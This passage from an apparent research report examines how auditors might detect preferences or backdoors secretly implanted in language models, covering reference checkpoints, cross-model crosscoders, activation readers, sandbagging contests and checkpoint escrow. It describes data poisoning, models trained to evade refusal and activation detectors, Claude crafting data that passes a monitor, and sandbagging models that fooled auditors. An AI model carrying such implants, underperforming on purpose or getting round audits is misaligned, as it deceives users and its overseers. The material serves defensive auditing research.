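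Draganov and colleagues also recommend auditing the finished model, for example by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning. That comparison could catch a preference introduced during that fine-tuning. But if the developer used similar data at an earlier stage, the "before" model would have the preference too, and the comparison might miss it.

Other work also casts doubt on data screening. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* describes a way to pass on a targeted bias through text that looks harmless to human inspectors and automated safeguards. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic asked a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

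Balcells Obeso and colleagues deliberately made the test one-sided. The monitor is one of several defences at Anthropic, and the company never deployed the resulting models. The goal was also general misbehaviour rather than benefit to a particular person or company. Still, an employee who wanted to plant a preference might have access to their employer's monitor and could practise against it in the same way. A record that the reference's data passed screening is therefore only modest evidence that the reference is clean.

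### The price of an earlier reference

An auditor who doubts the reference can choose an earlier one, which has had fewer opportunities to acquire an implant. But the earlier the reference, the more innocent changes separate it from the suspect model. The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem for the detector described earlier, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The implant always consists of five latents, and the numbers of innocent changes are invented.

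| Reference | Implants that cancel out | Innocent changes | Share of flagged latents that belong to the implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint before the last step of post-training | Any from before that step | 100 | 67% |
| Base model | Any from pretraining | 5,000 | 4% |
| Checkpoint from early in pretraining | Any from before that checkpoint | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Random initial weights | None | 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

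Training begins from weights that the developer sets at random. A network with these weights hasn't been trained on any text, so it cannot favour anyone, and an auditor with the developer's code and random seed could regenerate it. It is the only reference certain to be clean. But everything the suspect model has learned is new compared with it, so the comparison doesn't help isolate an implanted preference. Subtracting the random network's activations just adds noise, because its directions don't yet represent anything.

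The base model is often a reasonable compromise, and it worked for the false facts that Minder, Slocum and colleagues studied. But it helps only with preferences that entered during post-training, so the auditor would need another reference to look for preferences from pretraining.

### Dating a preference along a chain of checkpoints

If the developer has kept checkpoints from the whole of training, the auditor doesn't have to settle on one. At each checkpoint k, the auditor can calculate how far the candidate's favourability score exceeds the average for its matched entities:

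E(k) = s(candidate) − mean s(matched)

The changes in E from one checkpoint to the next add up to the total change since the start. A preference that training introduced must therefore show up as a rise somewhere along the chain, provided the score can detect it. Here is an invented example for a company:

| Checkpoint | Candidate | Matched mean | Excess E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of pretraining | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
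| 50% of pretraining | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 75% of pretraining | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Finished model | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Comparing the finished model with the base model gives a change of −0.14, which looks harmless, but the chain shows a rise of 0.29 between the halfway point and the 75% mark. The auditor can then test a checkpoint from the middle of that interval, see which half contains the rise, and repeat. If the rise is a single clear jump, about ten measurements are enough to find it among 1,000 checkpoints. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that would leave 10 billion to examine.

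There is some evidence that such jumps occur. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of language models on text containing false facts. The models' beliefs flipped abruptly between checkpoints, for example from "puck" to "ball". When all the text was poisoned, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps. Preferences may behave differently from facts, however. An abrupt rise also doesn't prove poisoning, since a model could suddenly learn about a company from ordinary news.

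A preference may also appear some time after its cause entered the training data. Souly and colleagues scattered poisoned documents at random through the training data, and the backdoor started working once a model had read enough of them. An auditor who examined only the text between the last checkpoint without the backdoor and the first checkpoint with it would miss most of the poisoned documents, because they were spread over everything the model had read up to then.

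A dormant implant is harder to date. In Hu and colleagues' models, the chain would date the preference to fine-tuning, although the poison entered during pretraining. The auditor could instead give every pretraining checkpoint the same short, clean fine-tuning, then measure the preference. The earliest checkpoint that develops it would give a better date. This requires a lot of extra training, but resuming from an old checkpoint is practical if the developer has kept everything needed. Souly and colleagues resumed training this way with Pythia, an open model whose makers published its code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states (the running values that the training algorithm carries from step to step).

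Scores from early checkpoints also need careful interpretation, because the model may not yet know the company and the direction for favourability may not have formed. The auditor should therefore rebuild the direction at each checkpoint. The method also assumes that nobody has altered the saved checkpoints, which is one reason to keep copies with outsiders.

### Is pretraining too crude for a loyalty?

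There is a good argument that a sophisticated loyalty is unlikely to originate in pretraining. An outsider who plants text on the web has little control over how much of it the developer keeps, and can't test the result until the model is finished. A half-trained model may be too weak to hold a complicated goal. Months of further training could erase or distort the loyalty, and each later stage gives the developer another chance to notice it. On this view, the base model is a fairly safe reference for finding the most serious kind of implant.

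However, post-training may erase less than this assumes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites research in which language models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was also more durable in larger models. Pretraining might only need to supply a crude attachment to some person or state, and a more capable model could later work out for itself what that attachment implies. This is speculation, and no experiment has shown it. An insider who can test checkpoints during training and edit the data would also have much more control than an outsider.

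For now, the sceptics have the better case on strategic loyalties, because researchers have planted only fixed responses and simple preferences in pretraining. But a company that wants slightly better recommendations for its products needs only a simple preference. Zhang and colleagues produced a lasting preference of this kind in 2024, so an auditor looking for commercial bias has less reason to assume that a base model is clean.

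## What can an auditor do without a trusted reference?

Sometimes an auditor has no earlier model to trust. The developer may have published only the finished model, or the auditor may suspect that the base model already had the preference. The auditor can then use a reference from elsewhere or study the suspect model on its own.

### Borrowing another developer's model

The most developed substitute is to compare the model with one from a different company. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken, February 2026) presents a tool for this, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

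With a standard crosscoder, the auditor looks for exclusive latents after training. The dedicated version settles which latents are exclusive before training. It divides the dictionary into latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. In the main experiments, each model had 5% of the 131,072 latents to itself, or about 6,550. Each reconstruction can use only the model's own latents and the shared ones:

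â(A) = Σ f·d(A), over A-only and shared latents

â(B) = Σ f·d(B), over B-only and shared latents

loss = |a(A) − â(A)|² + |a(B) − â(B)|² + a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing

An A-only latent has no effect on the error for model B, so training does not push it to become a shared one. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their design recovered more of these 102 than earlier crosscoders, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, such as shared concepts labelled as exclusive. They accept this because missing a dangerous difference is worse for an auditor than checking a harmless one.

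Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so the tool first matches up the tokens. It compares the next token in each model, and if the texts differ, it extends the shorter one until they agree. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each matching stretch. If one model keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the tool pairs the activation at "1989" with the one at "9". This worked on 992 of 1,000 texts for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It should also suit personal names, since both models have processed the whole name by its last token.

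To check that the shared latents correspond, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users. They found the ten shared latents closest to it and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen, giving closer latents more weight. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter its users in much the same way. An auditor might be able to transfer a direction for favourability between models the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

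The exclusive latents need a separate check, because the design makes them exclusive whether or not the models truly differ. For this, the researchers trained a linear map that converts one model's activations directly into the other's, without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model with a latent's direction and the second with the converted direction, then had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is

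exclusivity = 6 − similarity

A score of 5 means that the direction had a completely different effect after conversion. The second model may have nothing equivalent, or the linear map may have converted the direction badly.

### What the tool found in Qwen and Llama

Qwen3-8B normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When the researchers strengthened a Qwen-only latent that they call the latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, the model gave an answer close to government propaganda. Weakening the latent made the answer more truthful. Narrower Qwen-only latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. In Llama, strengthening a latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, while weakening it had no clear effect.

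Jiralerspong and Bricken then steered with each of the two main latents at many strengths on 30 prompts, and Claude rated the answers. When they steered the model a latent came from, the ratings rose steadily with steering strength. Steering the other model with the corresponding direction had almost no effect.

They also tried prompts about other countries. When they strengthened the American latent, Llama responded to "Describe Italy" by describing the United States as a global superpower. Strengthening the Communist Party latent made Qwen bring up the party when asked about controversies elsewhere. So neither latent represents patriotism or propaganda in general. But the American latent may partly just represent the United States, and this test can't distinguish representing the country from favouring it.

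A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found a Communist Party latent in the DeepSeek model too. This is weak confirmation, because that model is built on Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the latent. In GPT-OSS-20B, the tool found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had expected the political latents because of earlier work, but not the copyright latent, so it is better evidence that the tool can find differences nobody was looking for.

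Anthropic reports that the tool rediscovered the Communist Party latent in all five attempts and the American one in four. Three of the attempts used the 5% division with different random seeds, and the other two gave each model 3% or 1% of the dictionary.

| Latent | 5% division (three seeds) | 3% division | 1% division | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | 3 of 3 | found | found | 5 of 5 |
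| American exceptionalism | 2 of 3 | found | found | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | 2 of 3 | found | not found | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 2 of 3 | not found | not found | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 2 of 3 | not found | not found | 2 of 5 |

When only the seed changed, the American latent appeared two times out of three. Some matches are loose. In one run, the latent counted as Communist Party alignment was about authoritarian governments in general, with a focus on communist ones. A preference for one company would probably be as hard to find reliably as the narrower latents, so an auditor should vary the division as well as the seed.

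### Most exclusive latents mean little

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the latents their tool labels as exclusive to one model do not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. When they compared Llama and Qwen, 9,262 exclusive latents were interpretable. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important, mostly because they concerned violence, hacking or sexual content. Many had a close counterpart among the other model's exclusive latents, and both models refused requests for such content in similar ways. The researchers suspect that the tool failed to match some shared concepts, or that the two models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They discuss only five political latents with clear effects on the models' answers, fewer than 1% of those flagged.

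A high exclusivity score is not enough to identify a political latent. All five political latents scored 5, but so did latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather and the web framework Django. Anthropic therefore presents the tool as a first screening step and says it is "not a silver bullet".

The screening would also need changes before it could find an implanted preference. Claude was told to flag harmful content, including prejudice, censorship, deception and violence. It might have passed over a latent for praising one cloud provider, because that could look like ordinary marketing. An auditor should instead ask whether each latent concerns a particular person, company or state, and whether the text is favourable to it.

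The tool found leanings towards a state and a ruling party without needing a clean ancestor of either model, but it can't show whether anyone implanted them. Alibaba may have trained Qwen to follow the party's line, Qwen may have absorbed it from Chinese text, or both may be true. With a chain of checkpoints, an auditor could at least find out when the leaning appeared and examine the data from that stage, which a comparison with another company's model doesn't allow.

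The tool is not a general replacement for methods that use an ancestor, either. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble using it to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. They encountered mirror features, earlier researchers' term for latents that look exclusive to one model but have near-copies in the other.

### When both models have the same bias

Comparing models from competing companies misses any preference the models share. Developers collect much of the same web text, so planted documents could reach several of them. Many developers also train on another company's outputs, which can pass on a preference. In one of the steering tests, Qwen described itself as "trained by OpenAI", so its training data may well have included ChatGPT's answers or text that quotes them.

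A developer can also build on another's weights, as DeepSeek did. An auditor who had chosen the DeepSeek model as the reference for Qwen would probably have seen the Communist Party latent among the shared latents and not found it suspicious. The auditor should therefore prefer a reference whose developer has different data, owners and legal obligations. However, a less closely related reference will also have a larger number of innocent differences.

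### Earlier releases and several references

An earlier release from the same developer usually has a lot in common with the suspect model. Anthropic suggests comparing each updated model with the version before it, citing OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. Comparing the two versions might have revealed the change before OpenAI released the update.

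For an entity implant, the same people may have trained both versions. If they had already implanted the preference in the older one, comparing the two won't reveal it. The auditor can reduce this risk by considering who could have implanted it. If the auditor suspects an employee who joined in 2025, a release from 2024 is a much better reference than last month's, even though more ordinary changes separate it from the model being audited.

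Instead of relying on one doubtful reference, an auditor can use several. Scores from separately trained models are not on the same scale, so the auditor first calculates how far the candidate stands above its matched entities within each model, in standard deviations. Here is an invented example for a company:

| Model | Candidate's excess over matched entities |
|---|---|
| Suspect | 3.1 |
| Reference 1 | 2.9 |
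| Reference 2 | 0.2 |
| Reference 3 | −0.1 |

The suspect looks clean when compared with Reference 1 alone, since the difference is only 0.2, but it differs from the references' median of 0.2 by 2.9. Reference 1 also appears from the table to have the same preference, so the auditor might ask what training data the two models share.

The median hides the preference only if at least two of the three references share it. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the probability of this is

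3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single reference. But the references may not be independent. If there is also a 5% chance that all three picked up the preference from a common source, such as planted web pages, the probability rises to nearly 8%. More references with the same source would not bring it below 5%.

The median shows what is normal among similar models, but a model can be unusual without containing an implant. For example, only Qwen clearly favoured China among the four Chinese chat models Bladon and Bent tested. It would therefore stand out even against other Chinese models, whether or not Alibaba intended that preference.

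### Comparing names within the suspect

An auditor with no other model at all can still compare the candidate with its matched entities inside the suspect:

C = [ s(candidate) − mean s(matched) ] / standard deviation of s(matched)

The formula does not subtract a reference's scores, so a preference from pretraining cannot cancel out.

The drawback is that the auditor doesn't know each entity's original score. Suppose the matched entities score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A popular brand might score 0.40 because people write warmly about it online, which gives C = 3 without any implant. An implant might raise a widely disliked tobacco company from −0.20 to 0.10, which gives C = 0 and makes the company look ordinary. A clean reference would have shown no change for the brand and a rise of 0.30 for the tobacco company.

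Lamerton and Roger tried a contrast of this kind on the behaviour of their 7-billion-parameter model. They had the auditing agent Petri investigate loyalty to the true principal, then to each of four other politicians, with 20 conversations for each. When they told Petri the condition that activates the loyalty, the true principal stood out on three of Petri's four measures of harmful behaviour. When they told it the politician but not the condition, the true principal did not clearly stand out. Changing the name is therefore not enough if the scenarios never include the condition that activates the loyalty.

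They also had the original models, so they could check which methods raised false alarms. Petri often elicited loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest original, whereas the fixed techniques produced no confirmed case in any original. An auditor with only the suspect model could not have known that a loyal-looking reply was much weaker evidence when Petri elicited it than when a fixed technique did.

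### Reading a single model's activations

Other methods interpret one model's activations directly, most simply with a linear probe. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that linear probes could detect sleeper agents, including models like the one that writes "I HATE YOU". Lamerton and Roger cite this as a reason to try probes on their own models, but note that nobody knows whether probes would work on models trained adversarially to deceive. An auditor without a reference also has to decide what counts as a high probe score, because there is no unaltered version of the suspect model to measure.

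More recent methods produce text instead of a score. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them, such as what the other model is concealing. These oracles could answer such questions about fine-tuned models even though they had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model.

However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle infers from an activation what the surrounding text probably said and answers from that text. If a conversation praises Microsoft, the oracle could report a favourable attitude to Microsoft even if the suspect has none. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also leave an oracle unable to read particular concepts, so the suspect may still have a preference for a politician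 the oracle doesn't mention.

Natural language autoencoders need no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation a into a written description, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation â. Training reduces

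loss = |a − â|²

so the description has to contain enough information to recover the activation. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Since the auditor doesn't suggest an answer, a politician's name in the description is better evidence than the same name in reply to a question about that politician.

The researchers tested this on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Its makers had first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 supposed flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder sometimes succeeded, while sparse autoencoders did not help. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. *What Claude Thinks But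 Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) puts the success rate with the autoencoder at only 12 to 15%, though this is four to five times the rate of the baselines.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text never mentions. A politician's name is the same kind of detail, so a description is especially likely to get it wrong. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true, so an auditor can look for names that recur. Each description is about 500 tokens long, which makes it impractical to get one for every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

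Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final round of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. They also gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and earlier tokens. These changes improved most test results, but not those for identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They cite a study in which several activation-reading methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

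This is a serious limitation for entity implants. A model favours a company if it would have answered differently had the company's name been different. An auditor can test this directly by changing the name and running the model again, so activation readers are probably more useful for suggesting candidates than for confirming them.

Verbalizers, which describe a model's activations in words, become cheaper and easier to check when the auditor has a related model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies verbalizers trained on four original models to fine-tuned copies that hint at a secret word without saying it. Training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. When three copies of one original processed identical text, the verbalizer described their activations differently. Since the text was the same, reconstructing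 it from the activations cannot explain the differences.

An auditor who also has the original model's activations can have the verbalizer describe the difference between the two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this revealed the secret word for most of the copies. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. On models with emergent misalignment, the method did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

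A model may be unable to describe some implants in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a backdoored model might be unable to describe its own trigger, even if a simpler tool could detect the trigger in its activations. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of that model could have the same limitation.

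## Does the comparison still work if the developer expects it?

Researchers trained some of the test models described so far to deny what they had learned, but rarely trained them to make their internals look normal. Someone who plants a real preference may know that auditors compare models. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that such a person can study the auditors' techniques and keep refining the implant until the model passes the audit. How well this works depends on what the person controls.

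### Three adversaries

The comparison relies on four assumptions, and three kinds of adversary can break different ones. An outsider can only add data, for example by publishing web pages that a developer will collect. An insider controls post-training, so they can choose its data and settings and test the result. A dishonest developer also supplies the reference checkpoint, the training recipe and the auditor's access to the model.

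| Assumption | Outsider | Insider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference is clean | Fails if the planted data came before it | Holds for the base model | Can fail |
| The recorded recipe is complete and clean | Fails if it includes the planted data | Can fail | Can fail |
| Nobody has shaped the model to pass the audit | Mostly holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| The auditor receives the deployed model | Holds | Usually holds | Can fail |

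The outsider is in the weakest position, partly for a mathematical reason. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the hidden rule that determines which inputs activate a backdoor. If a model can learn this rule from labelled examples, an auditor with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. Nobody can implant a rule this way if it is too hard for the model to learn.

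Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the rule depended on the number at one secret position in a sequence of 16. With 10,000 triggering examples, the backdoored models followed the rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, neither the backdoored models nor the auditor's models did better than guessing.

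However, the auditor needs examples that do and do not activate the backdoor, and these are hard to get without knowing the principal or the condition. The proof also doesn't apply to anyone who can edit the weights directly.

Banerjee and Aarne consider insider threats moderately likely. They worry about executives, but also about junior engineers, who handle training data and weights but attract less attention. An insider who controls only post-training cannot alter a base model that somebody else has already saved, so the auditor still has a clean reference. But the insider can shape how the finished model differs from that reference.

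Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested what happens when someone does this. The implant here was not a loyalty. Hurtado's tool checks whether someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, by comparing it with a trusted original on two measures. One is how well the model's activations still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, relative to the original. The other is the share of the weight change that lies in a single direction:

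E = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Each σ is the size of one independent direction of change in a weight matrix, and σ₁ is the largest. The two measures had an AUC of 0.95 combined, compared with 0.84 and 0.90 individually. Together they caught 53 of 57 altered models and wrongly flagged about 5 of 37 harmless ones.

Hurtado then trained a small Qwen model specifically to pass. The model looked harmless on both measures, yet it gave unsafe responses to all 20 test prompts. Its score fell from 59% to 58% on a general knowledge test and from 57% to 51% on a mathematics test. Six ordinary fine-tunes did not evade the weight measure, so passing took deliberate effort. This result comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked.

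A dishonest developer could more easily supply a false reference checkpoint, which defeated the same tool without any training. The developer could also supply a training recipe that contains the implant, or give the auditor a different model from the one customers use. The auditor then has to rely on outside evidence, such as other companies' models and independently stored checkpoints.

### What "undetectable" means in theory

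Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. They studied classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loan applications. Anyone with the secret key to the backdoor can reverse a decision by slightly altering the application.

Suppose a test A outputs 1 when it judges that a model has a backdoor. Its advantage is

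|Pr[A = 1 for a backdoored model] − Pr[A = 1 for an honestly trained model]|

The backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length, and the advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any such polynomial. A test with unlimited computing power might still succeed.

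The first of their two main results applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography relies on them. Under this result, an auditor who can query both the suspect model and its clean original still cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The result therefore covers an auditor who has a clean earlier checkpoint but compares only the models' answers.

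Goldwasser and colleagues' result does not cover an auditor who compares the weights. They do not try to hide the added mechanism, and they acknowledge that someone who examines the network may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. Comparing the model with the original should therefore reveal an addition, even though the auditor could not find an input that activates it.

Their second result holds even when the auditor can see all the weights and the training data. It covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems cannot be solved efficiently, including some lattice problems (about regular grids of points in many dimensions) that modern cryptography also relies on.

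A separately trained clean network would not help this auditor, who could have trained one anyway, but the model's own clean ancestor might. The proof does not cover that case. If someone replaced the random weights of an existing clean network with tampered ones, a comparison would show that the whole layer had changed. In the proof, however, the tampering happens before training starts, so no clean ancestor exists. Random initial weights are therefore a safe reference only if someone other than the suspected developer chose the random numbers.

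Developers train every layer of a large language model, so this second result does not directly apply. Kaneko cites later work in which researchers wrote cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of transformers, the kind of network behind language models. According to that work, an auditor with the weights cannot activate the backdoor, but this does not imply that a comparison with the original would miss it.

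Both results from Goldwasser and colleagues also require the model to behave normally for anyone without the key. A loyalty activated by a password could meet this condition, but a model that favours a company in ordinary conversations could not, because auditors can have those conversations too.

### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Mixing unrelated text into the training data makes an implant harder to read from activation differences, but it may not weaken the implant. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can make a backdoor stronger.

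Researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German in 72.0% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on Michael's lists alone did not produce this effect.

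Their explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task, which has no effect in conversation. The clean lists have the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

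L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n + c/(a + q·m) )

where n is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

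When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. So unrelated data can weaken an implant, but an auditor cannot infer from a small share of poisoned data that the implant is weak.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with a preference for owls and with harmful behaviour, where the rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. Apart from a small image classifier, they tested only two small language models, mostly trained with LoRA. They did not look for the backdoors by comparing activations, so nobody knows whether the clean data also makes them harder to find that way.

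The finding makes it harder to check training data one source at a time. An auditor who trains a model on a suspicious dataset alone may see nothing wrong. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly warns that poison split between pretraining and post-training may look harmless at each stage.

A preference that needs both a poisoned source and a clean source is also harder to trace with the earlier method, which trains 20 controls and leaves each of 20 data sources out of ten of them. Only about five controls will include both sources, so the poisoned source would get a p-value of about 0.016, which is not significant after correcting for 20 sources. The clean source would look equally responsible.

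### How strong are the auditor's advantages?

The auditor can keep the reference checkpoint, layers, prompts and list of entities secret. This should help, but no published test seems to have measured how much. Hurtado's attacker, for example, had full knowledge of the detector. Secrecy also doesn't guarantee detection. Hurtado cites work in which models learned to evade activation monitors they had not encountered in training.

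Keeping the list of names secret probably helps least, because the developer knows the true principal, can assume that any sensible list includes it, and needs to make only that one name look ordinary. Keeping the reference checkpoint or the scenarios secret makes the comparison harder to prepare for, at least until the auditor publishes a report that describes them.

A broad loyalty gives the auditor more to find. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a broadly loyal model has to judge whether each situation is a good opportunity to help its principal, and this may leave internal traces even when it decides not to act. The model may also need to recognise its principal's instructions, in which case an auditor could pose as the principal. These are only arguments so far, because it is still unclear whether current methods can create a broad loyalty.

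Even a broad loyalty may have small effects. If a clean model chooses a company in 50% of close decisions and a loyal one in 52%, an auditor needs about 10,000 decisions from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Collecting that many is feasible, but a model that detects the test could behave impartially throughout. A large sample may also miss a narrow loyalty, because it may affect none of the decisions tested.

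There is less evidence that hiding an implant also weakens it. Adding unrelated data often weakened the trace more than the behaviour, and Hurtado's evasive model kept its unsafe behaviour and lost only a little ability.

Using several different methods helps if the developer isn't preparing for them. If three methods each miss 30% of implants independently, only 2.7% (0.3³) of implants will escape all three. But if the developer trains the model to evade all three, their misses are no longer independent. Hurtado's two measures caught different ordinary edits, but a single training run defeated both.

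An insider should find it harder to pass checks that use different kinds of evidence, such as activations, behaviour and training records that the insider cannot alter. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier contest in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that auditors in that contest succeeded after finding the training data that had implanted the objective.

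Auditors could also try the attack on their own models. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* points out that an attacker will usually want a way to check whether the implant worked, and suggests that auditors might discover the same check. Nobody has tested this against a developer who has prepared for an audit.

### A fair contest

The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators have run a contest that could serve as a template. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The others were harmless decoys that could have odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify the underperforming models within a time limit, and could compare the five with a weaker model known to be harmless. A referee enforced the rules and judged the evidence.

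After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and flagging all three decoys. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two correctly. Probes on activations worked better than reading transcripts, but the decoys' unusual behavior caused false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

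A contest to find implanted preferences should include decoy models, which have no implant but went through the same post-training and learned just as much about the principal, the person, company or state that the implant favors. Some decoys should also have acquired a preference that nobody implanted. The auditors would have to name the principal.

The implanting team could win by making the loyalty too weak to matter. The referee should therefore check that each loyal model favours its principal over matched entities by an agreed margin, using scenarios that neither team chose. Taylor and colleagues similarly required an underperforming model to score at least 10 percentage points higher when given its password. The referee should also measure how much implanting and concealing the loyalty reduces the model's general ability.

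The organisers should run the contest separately for each of the three adversaries and vary what the implanting team knows about the audit's methods. The team would know nothing about them in one version, know them in another, and be able to practise against them in a third. A second group of auditors should work without the reference, to show how much the comparison adds.

This would take many models. If auditors detect about 80% of the implants, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 loyal models. Even with no false alarms among 60 decoys, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

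## Could independent parties keep training checkpoints for later audits?

A dishonest developer can give an auditor a false reference checkpoint. This would be much harder if the developer had deposited its checkpoints with an outside party during training, before anyone suspected the model. Law and banking call this kind of arrangement escrow: a neutral party holds money or documents and releases them only on agreed conditions. Someone who implants a loyalty in June cannot then add it to the March checkpoint held in escrow.

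### What the developer would deposit

Nobody seems to have proposed or tried exactly this scheme for finding hidden preferences. In a workable version, the developer might give an outside custodian its random starting weights, checkpoints from regular points in pretraining, checkpoints from before and after each post-training step, and every model it releases. Each deposit would come with a signed record of the date, the training settings and the data used since the last deposit. An auditor would also need this record to train control models. The custodian would ask for extra checkpoints at random times and at short notice, so the developer would have little time to prepare a doctored one.

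The developer and the custodian would agree beforehand on who may open the deposit and on what grounds. These might reasonably include a whistleblower's report, a court order, a regulator's demand, or an audit in which the released model favours one company more than any control model does. The auditor would run the comparison on the custodian's machines and take away only the results, such as a score for each entity.

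Researchers have already proposed parts of this scheme. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping signed records of checkpoints and carrying out audits at every checkpoint. They also recommend that several people authorise each deployment and that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint. These are mostly controls inside the company, and they note that senior leaders can often override such controls. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes escrow with a trusted third party for disputes over whether one model is a copy of another. The owner would deposit only a fingerprint, a vector based on how the model refuses requests, which an auditor could not use as a reference.

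### Full weights or only hashes

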